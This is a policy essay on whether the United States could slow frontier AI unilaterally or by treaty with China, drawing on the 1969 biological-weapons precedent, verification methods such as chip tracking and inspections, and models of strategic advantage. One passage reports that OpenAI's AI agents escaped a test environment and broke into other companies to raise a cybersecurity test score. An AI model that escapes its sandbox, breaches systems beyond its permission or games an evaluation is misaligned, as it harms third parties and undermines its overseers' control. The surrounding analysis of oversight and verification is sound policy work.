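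Estimates of the real gap between American and Chinese AI are rough. Amodei wrote in November 2026, in the passage StanislavKrym quotes, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In May, Anthropic put the lead at several months or more and thought that tighter controls on chips and copying could extend it to 12 to 24 months. Both estimates come from Anthropic, which campaigns for those controls.

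Even the largest estimates of the lead allow only a short delay. In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. By this arithmetic, a year's delay uses up a year of lead, whether the country stops for 12 months or works at half speed for 24. A one-year delay would use up the whole lead under the largest current estimate, and a two-year delay would use up the largest lead that Anthropic thinks possible. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he considers an agreement with China probably necessary.

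The formula also assumes that normal speed stays the same. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace of American progress had doubled while China's had not changed, the United States could work at half its new speed without losing any of its lead. But METR's estimate covers only one company, and Chinese developers may be speeding up too. Faster progress also means more can happen in a month, so each month of lead may be worth more than before.

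### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. They had broken into at least two other companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described another pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

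Both pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own systems, so they are weak evidence that a company will slow down as a precaution. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns that summer were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic's delay was closer to a precaution. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first main stage in building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. He also said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Better protection also makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing the weights.

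Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model underestimates the effect slightly. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Three days is less than 2 percent of a six-month lead.

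Amodei also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. These waits would matter more, provided that developers kept to them throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

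| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses rely on the same model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

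Outsiders also cannot easily tell a real delay from an ordinary gap in the schedule. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

Anthropic's steps show that a leading company can accept some delay without waiting for its rivals. But they are too small to test whether restraint gives China the lead, because a delay of a few days or weeks would not help Chinese companies much.

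### How rivals responded

Amodei's competitors replied to his September essay within hours. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. None of these replies committed a company to a particular delay. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken out against a slowdown two days earlier.

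On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Anthropic had adopted embedded evaluators on its own less than three weeks before, so its competitors were now agreeing, at least on paper, to a version of Anthropic's first step. But the accord relies on the companies to police themselves, and Basu describes its message as an instruction to press ahead. OpenAI announced a range of more autonomous products the same day.

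China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering two days after the September essay, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development* reports that the research group Omdia thinks Beijing saw such calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage.

Beijing had some reason to think so. In the same essay, Amodei called for both a slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China, and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Nixon, by contrast, gave up biological weapons without trying to hold back Soviet biology. China's answer to Amodei is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if the United States slowed down and asked for nothing.

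The computer scientist Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, later addressed the slowdown more directly. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, he said that "development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Gao is an adviser, so his remark does not settle government policy. The US and China have also taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

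The Soviet Union promised to give up biological weapons but secretly kept developing them, whereas Chinese officials and advisers have so far publicly refused to slow AI. This is discouraging for anyone hoping China would reciprocate, but if the American government slowed down anyway, it would at least know that China had not.

### Can public pressure be conditional?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI. He considers it democratic accountability at work, but thinks hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic worries. Similarly, in 1969, public anger over a chemical weapons scandal helped end the US biological weapons program and did much to determine when Nixon acted. Public pressure can produce restraint that isn't aimed at the greatest danger. A local campaign that blocks a data center may slow AI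 a little, but it doesn't affect how carefully a company tests its models.

The AI laws that American states have passed so far mostly require transparency. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Amodei supported, require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The federal government has occasionally gone further. According to Parekh, in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

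People are now proposing stricter rules. Amodei wants Congress to require the 60-to-90-day waiting period and to let the government block the training or release of dangerous models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement.

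Restraint of this kind is hard to make conditional on what China does. People who oppose AI because of electricity bills or lost jobs have no reason to change their minds when a Chinese company releases a better model. Similarly, nothing the Soviet Union did in 1969 would have reassured Americans who feared a nerve gas accident near their homes. If US states pass their own limits, as Amodei thinks they should be free to do, a president will also find it hard to offer China looser or tighter American rules in a negotiation.

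Congress could make the rules on testing, security and incident reporting permanent, because they protect Americans whatever China does, and let the waiting period vary. Amodei already wants a qualified agency to be able to lengthen the waiting period. Congress could tell the agency to do so if China adopted similar limits, or to shorten it if the American lead fell below a certain level. Russia's 2019 moratorium on intermediate-range missiles had a similar condition.

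A conditional rule would depend on good information about Chinese progress and on who interpreted it. The KGB's briefings about a continuing American program helped justify the Soviet one. An AI company that wanted to speed up would have a similar reason to exaggerate its Chinese rivals' progress, so Congress would be unwise to leave the judgment to the industry.

Rules that do not depend on China would avoid this problem, and Beijing might find them more believable because Washington could not easily drop them. But companies under public pressure may prefer to make a small concession. Melvin Laird gave up biological weapons partly to save the chemical ones, and a developer could likewise accept a 14-day wait in the hope of avoiding a 90-day one. Amodei's support for a binding minimum of 60 to 90 days is evidence that this was not Anthropic's motive. But unless Congress passes such a law,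 the 14-day wait will remain an experiment that Anthropic can end at any time.

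## Could a rival hide an AI program as the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat?

A rule that tightens or loosens with Chinese AI progress works only if Washington can see that progress. Biopreparat stayed hidden for well over a decade, partly because it looked like an ordinary drug business and foreigners had no right to inspect it. A large AI program needs computing equipment that is much harder to hide, but outsiders who find the equipment still don't know what the computers are doing.

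### Silos, fermenters and data centers

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask whether an outsider can tell the military use of a technology that governments might want to limit from its civilian use, and how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry and the armed forces. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology closely. If it is widespread in both, they will see many other secrets during the inspection.

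Long-range missiles were once hard to tell apart from space rockets, but missile silos are easy to identify. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States wanted inspections to tell them apart, Moscow refused, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States could then tell them apart by satellite, and it stopped demanding inspections. Watching the missiles also revealed little else, because rockets had few other uses.

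Fermenters are hard to inspect because the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or anthrax, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, uses this comparison to think about AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He adds that the BWC still has no inspectors partly because of such physical features and partly because governments quarreled over biodefense and export controls.

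A nuclear enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so a satellite image cannot show what it is for. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, and governments have let inspectors into them.

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to be as hard a case for arms control as biotechnology, because military software looks like civilian software and both are spreading widely. Daley considers the largest AI data centers easier to monitor than fermenters but harder than missile silos. Thousands of advanced chips need a building, a great deal of power, cooling and a supply chain that runs through a few companies. But the same chips may serve a commercial chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day.

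Vaynman and Volpe wrote about military uses of AI, while Daley writes about very large training runs, whoever orders them. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, an inspector only has to establish how much computation went into a model, not whether the model is a weapon. Establishing the amount of computation is easier than establishing what a tank of bacteria is for.

### Why access is hard to grant

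Measuring computation still requires information from inside the data center, which the owner may have good reasons to withhold. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. A deal has to reveal enough to catch a cheater, but not so much that it helps the other side win a war. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so two governments cannot make a deal that would benefit them both.

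Coe and Vaynman's cases include the inspections in Iraq, which Smithson regards as evidence that verification can work. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive visits because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of that period covered large warships, which spies could monitor. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could watch from outside.

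An inspector in an AI data center might learn how quickly a country can mobilize its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading developer organizes its research. Daley warns that better analysis increases the risk of exposing such secrets as well as reducing it. A system that can spot a banned training run in power and network data can also use that data to infer a company's development schedule. A government that fears this will release less data. Its rival will then be less sure that the government is complying, and the rival's skeptics will demand more access.

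Science cannot determine how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. The governments settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

As a partial remedy, Daley proposes monitoring that lets the inspector learn whether the country complied and as little else as possible, and lets the country check what information left the building. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

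### What monitors could check

The proposals are at very different stages:

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Where AI chips are and who owns them | Feasible for new chips; harder for those already sold |
| Declared training runs | Whether a known run stayed within a limit | Needs new law and better technical checks |
| Hardware records | What the machines in a known data center did | Under research |
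| Inspections | Whether the records match the machines | Routine in nuclear power; largely new for AI |
| Whistleblower protection | Sites and projects that nobody declared | Established in American financial regulation |

Chips are the most promising place to start looking for a hidden AI program. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and concludes that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data center. Unlike the fermenters used to grow bacteria for weapons, advanced chips depend on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

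Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

Large computing sites are hard to hide. Researchers often measure them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, outsiders can still find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Smaller ones are much harder to find, and if a government is trying to hide a site, outsiders cannot rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

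Hardware records are an attempt to let inspectors check a data center's work without seeing its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a computing cluster and the outside world, so that neither country has to trust the other's chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar scheme in which the inspector receives only a coded fingerprint of each record. The inspector can later request a random sample of the originals, which a secure system checks against the fingerprints without revealing their contents. Such a scheme could detect false reports about a declared data center's work, but it cannot find an undeclared one.

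People may be more useful than sensors for finding undeclared projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, some of them not yet usable, and puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding secret projects. Scher suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

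The Soviet case supports this ranking, because defectors revealed far more than satellites did, but the first senior defector came very late. A government running a secret AI project could restrict its staff as the KGB restricted Biopreparat's. But Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a rival's intelligence service would have a fairly short list of people to watch.

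Inspections have good precedents outside AI. American regulators have stationed permanent inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

Enforcing export controls could give governments some practice at verifying a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection of data centers as relatively established, but says that auditing how much computing a cloud company supplies to its customers is new. It suggests that governments could test such methods on exported chips before relying on them in a treaty.

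### A draft treaty with numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has written out what a strict agreement might require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform:

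| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Running a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a monitored facility |

These are low limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would ban training another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

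The limit on clusters supports the limit on training, because an unmonitored cluster could break the training limit only very slowly. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so reaching 10²⁴ operations would take them about 63 million seconds, or two years of running nonstop at full speed.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The agreement would also ban research that makes frontier models more capable or helps people evade verification. Members would check compliance with this ban through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

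China and the United States would be the first members of an executive council that approves challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites). The draft's third article requires consensus for the council's active decisions. This wording seems to let either country block a challenge inspection of its own territory, much as Moscow could veto a Security Council investigation under the BWC. Continuous access to declared sites would make such a veto less damaging, but challenge inspections matter most at undeclared sites.

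Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet, and propose reaching it in stages. They also accept that verification might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

### The optimistic view and its weak points

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a more hopeful scenario, in which the United States and China move almost all AI chips into data centers that the other country can audit. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a contributor to the scenario, the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and have the monitoring technology ready in one to two years. The group thinks a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

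If those numbers are right, a rival could hide an AI program but would gain little from it. The numbers are far from certain, though. *Additional research for Plan A* says the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that more efficient algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no monitoring, in a little over four years. A project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents now would need fewer than 10,000 in just over two years, and could fit in a site that outsiders would struggle to find.

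Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, delivering roughly two years' worth of improvement at once. MIRI proposes banning the research itself, but that is the hardest rule to check. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. But researchers need many more chips to confirm that an idea works at full scale, which gives monitors a second chance to detect the research.

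Developers can make an existing model more capable without a large training run by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A rule about training would not cover this, and Daley concludes that the amount of training is a useful warning sign for now but won't always be. The MIRI draft limits further training of old models but says that controlling how people run finished models would take more invasive monitoring.

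Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to go missing. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many smuggled chips are probably in large data centers that an inventory would find. But sales records, which are supposed to make the inventory easy, would be misleading for smuggled chips.

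A country that steals a finished model has no training run to declare or conceal. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) warns that a competent adversary could obtain American developers' secrets. Harris and Harris told TIME that even the most advanced data centers then under construction were probably vulnerable (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). The thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, so an inventory of chips would reduce the damage even though a limit on training would not.

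The fall in the computation needed is the most serious of these problems for the optimistic view, because it makes every other kind of monitoring less reliable each year. *AI 2040* accounts for this by treating the agreement as a way to gain a decade or two, not as a permanent arrangement. An agreement that lasted even five years would give governments much more time than any American lead can.

### Would detection come in time?

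Western governments took about eight years to strongly suspect that the Soviet program existed. Nobody has identified any military harm from that delay, but one that long would make monitoring AI pointless. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A secret project that started level with the leader might get well ahead in that time or less. Daley writes that a system which detects a banned run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning."

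Coe and Vaynman's model helps to show why speed matters. Consider a country that has promised not to build something and is deciding whether to cheat. In each period, say a month:

- *p* is the chance that its secret work succeeds.
- *q* is the chance that the rival catches it if the work has not yet succeeded.
- *V* is the value of keeping the agreement, which the country loses if it is found out.
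- *G* is what it gains from succeeding, and *c* is the cost of trying.

The agreement ends if the work succeeds, since the model assumes that success becomes known immediately, or if the work fails and the rival notices. The chance of one or the other is *p* + *q*(1 − *p*). Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the country keeps its promise if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

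[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)]*V* ≥ *pG* − *c*

Suppose that *V* = 10, *G* = 40 and *c* = 1. If the secret work has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each month, the condition becomes 1 + 9*q* ≥ 3, so *q* must be at least 2/9:

| Chance of success each month | Chance of detection needed each month |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 30% | More than 100%, so no detection rate is enough |

The values are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen. When success would be very valuable, faster work requires much better monitoring to deter cheating. Beyond a certain speed, even perfect monitoring fails, because the expected gain outweighs the punishment. If anything, the model understates how attractive cheating can be, since the Soviet Union also kept its successes secret.

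The Soviet program continued despite private protests, so an AI agreement would need consequences agreed in advance as well as a way to detect violations. Daley suggests continuous reporting during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with extra inspections and could escalate to a loss of market access.

The MIRI draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can use existing AI. A government that quit the agreement could therefore start a large training run quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everybody would lose the benefits of AI in the meantime.

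Monitoring also takes time to prepare. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing methods that later went into the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks joint technical work on AI should start before any treaty negotiations and proceed in short cycles. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, made a small start by examining how far the two countries could cooperate on verification.

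### Watching a rival without a treaty

All the inspections described above require the rival's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ten methods into those a country can use on its own, those that need access to the other country, and those that need an agreement about hardware. If the United States slowed its AI development alone, it would have only the first group.

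The United States has better ways to monitor a rival's AI program than it had to monitor Biopreparat. Satellites can find large data centers, as *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists) shows. Intelligence agencies can also trace spending, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. Washington can attach conditions to the chips that American companies sell, but not to smuggled chips or chips that China makes itself. None of these methods would show what China was using a data center to train.

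Recent diplomacy has not provided inspection rights either. The hotline for AI incidents came out of a September 2026 summit in Washington, where the two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Compliance would be even harder to check than compliance with a ban on biological weapons, because the promise concerns software inside weapons.

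If the United States slowed down alone, China would have promised nothing, so it would have no violation to hide. American agencies would be trying to measure the gap between the two countries rather than detect cheating. A wrong estimate could still hurt the United States. Suppose Washington believes it is seven months ahead and works at half speed for six months, expecting to keep a four-month lead. If it was really only four months ahead, it will have one month left. A government that can see its rival only from outside would do better to slow down for a few weeks at a time, and look again before each extension, than to commit to a long delay.

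## Where does the comparison with commercial AI fail?

Ending the biological weapons program saved the United States roughly $26 million a year. The program had no customers, so the government gave up no revenue. Slowing AI would cost money across much of the American economy.

### A technology that earns money

Nixon got credit for renouncing biological weapons, but a president who slowed AI might have to explain a fall in people's savings. Axios reported in July 2026 that about 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of US wealth rested on the same shares. Share prices depend on expected growth, so investors could lose a great deal within days of an announced slowdown, even if sales kept rising. The shares would keep some of their value, since companies could still sell their existing models.

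Nixon could give up biological weapons without giving up civilian biology. A frontier model has no separate military part to remove, because the same system can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. A limit strict enough to reduce the danger would therefore take away some of the benefits.

China would also give up commercial gains by slowing AI. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a policy package from eight Chinese government agencies that promotes AI throughout manufacturing. AI's commercial value makes restraint harder than it was in 1969 and makes a rival less likely to follow a country that slows down.

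### Companies make most of the decisions

In 1969 one president chose among four options for the US biological weapons program, and the Army destroyed its stocks. In commercial AI, a handful of companies decide how fast to train new models and when to release them, and each has competitors whose models are within a few months of its own.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI researcher Miles Brundage describes how competition affects safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if other developers did. Outside testing before a release had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the change, but he thinks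 competition also contributed, because companies kept releasing models with faults they could have found.

The number of developers matters because the least careful one may determine what happens to everybody. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working toward AI with general human abilities. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model, so the number that matters today is much smaller, though still more than one.

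Private control makes a small step easier, because a company can pause without asking Congress or the Joint Chiefs, as the pauses of 2026 showed. But a company that pauses alone may lose business to a competitor in the same city, so it will probably end its pause sooner than a government would. The US government could remove that disadvantage by binding all American developers at once, leaving only foreign competition.

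### What would replace nuclear weapons?

American officials could give up anthrax because they had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons still deter an invasion, but they cannot protect a power grid from hackers or make a factory more productive. A country that fell behind in AI would need another way to do those things.

The best candidate is a large stock of computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI improves, chips increasingly substitute for people. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and workers, even if each one is no better than a rival's. So the United States could hold back its next model and still get more work out of the current one.

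Individual companies show a similar gap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The same article notes that companies can partly make up for a shortage of chips by using them more efficiently, as DeepSeek did.

Compute is a less reliable fallback than the nuclear arsenal was. An American compute advantage depends on China continuing to have fewer chips, whereas the American nuclear deterrent in 1969 did not depend on keeping nuclear weapons out of Soviet hands. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed.

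### Could a lead become permanent?

Some people expect the country with the best AI to dominate the world, whereas nobody in 1969 thought that of the country with the best biological weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls it deeply uncertain whether AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage, which it defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes in every field and to keep that position indefinitely.

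One argument for a permanent lead is economic. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. If AI caused such growth, the leading country could pull further ahead each year without attacking anyone.

Ideas usually leak, which has helped countries catch up in the past. In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant thought that preventing leaks would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replied that leaks happen at an ordinary human pace, so if a country progressed at 100 times the normal speed, spies and departing employees would not carry its ideas abroad 100 times faster.

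Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tested the economic argument with a model of two competing economies. The leader starts with an advantage of 3 to 24 months in the quality of its AI, how widely it uses it and how much hardware it has. After that, some forces narrow the gap, such as imitation, and others widen it, such as spending the profits on more chips. Because nobody knows how strong these forces are, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn from very wide ranges:

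| Result after 20 years | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The economies converge | About 21% |
| The gap tends to widen, but the leader's income is less than 100 times the follower's | About 28% |
| The leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's | About 51% |

In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. Of the runs with a 100-fold gap, 96 percent included self-reinforcing AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the next improvement. The other 4 percent reached that gap mainly by reinvesting income in hardware.

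These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose and on the model's assumptions that AI can fully replace human labor and that nobody loses control of it. The model is more useful for showing that a permanent lead depends mostly on whether AI progress speeds up further progress strongly enough.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a huge lead in AI would be decisive in war. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but no great power can safely invade it.

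To escape this, the leader would need either a nearly perfect missile defense or a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work the first time, because nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Meanwhile, the other side could add decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country.

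*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) offers a partial reply. Governments are very slow to modify their strategic weapons, so an enemy whose AI greatly accelerated science might find weaknesses faster than the defender could repair them. The paper also suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, though this would risk an arms race.

Fearon argues convincingly that an AI leader could not simply conquer a nuclear power. The argument applies less to a country that grows extremely rich while its rivals stay the same, and Fearon accepts that better AI might help a country take territory its opponent considers less than vital. A country that stopped alone could therefore lose much more than the United States could have in 1969, even if world domination is unlikely.

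Governments may also act on a fear that turns out to be wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a rival might expect the United States to use a decisive advantage to destroy its independence, and might risk nuclear war to prevent that. Believing that a lead is decisive therefore makes slowing down look more dangerous to the leader, but it also makes racing more dangerous for both countries.

### Would slowing the United States slow China?

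If Chinese developers depend on American progress, a unilateral slowdown would hold them back as well. *America First*, a newsletter post prompted by the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, points out that American companies warn that China would overtake them if they slowed down, yet also say that China keeps up by copying them.

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. That record fits the copying theory, but two groups working independently at similar speeds could also stay about seven months apart.

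tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, built with China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and distillation.

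Reuters looked at distillation in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

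An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for chips. *America First* notes that American companies have also adopted techniques pioneered in China. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that some American developers now build products on Chinese models.

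The lead formula from the earlier discussion of slowdowns can include this dependence. Let *q* be the share of Chinese progress that rises and falls with the American pace. If the United States works at a fraction *f* of its normal speed, China works at (1 − *q*) + *qf*. Over *t* months the United States then loses

(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*t*

months of its lead. If the United States starts seven months ahead and works at half speed for a year, the results are:

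| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the American pace | China's speed | Remaining American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 1 month |
| 40% | 80% of normal | 3.4 months |
| 80% | 60% of normal | 5.8 months |

The formula assumes that China slows immediately. But Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on the market, so the American lead would shrink faster at first.

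Nobody has a good estimate of *q*. *America First* admits that its argument is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. Researchers could train two copies of an open Chinese model, one with outputs from American models and one without, and compare them. That would measure the value of distillation for one model, but not the value of American ideas in general.

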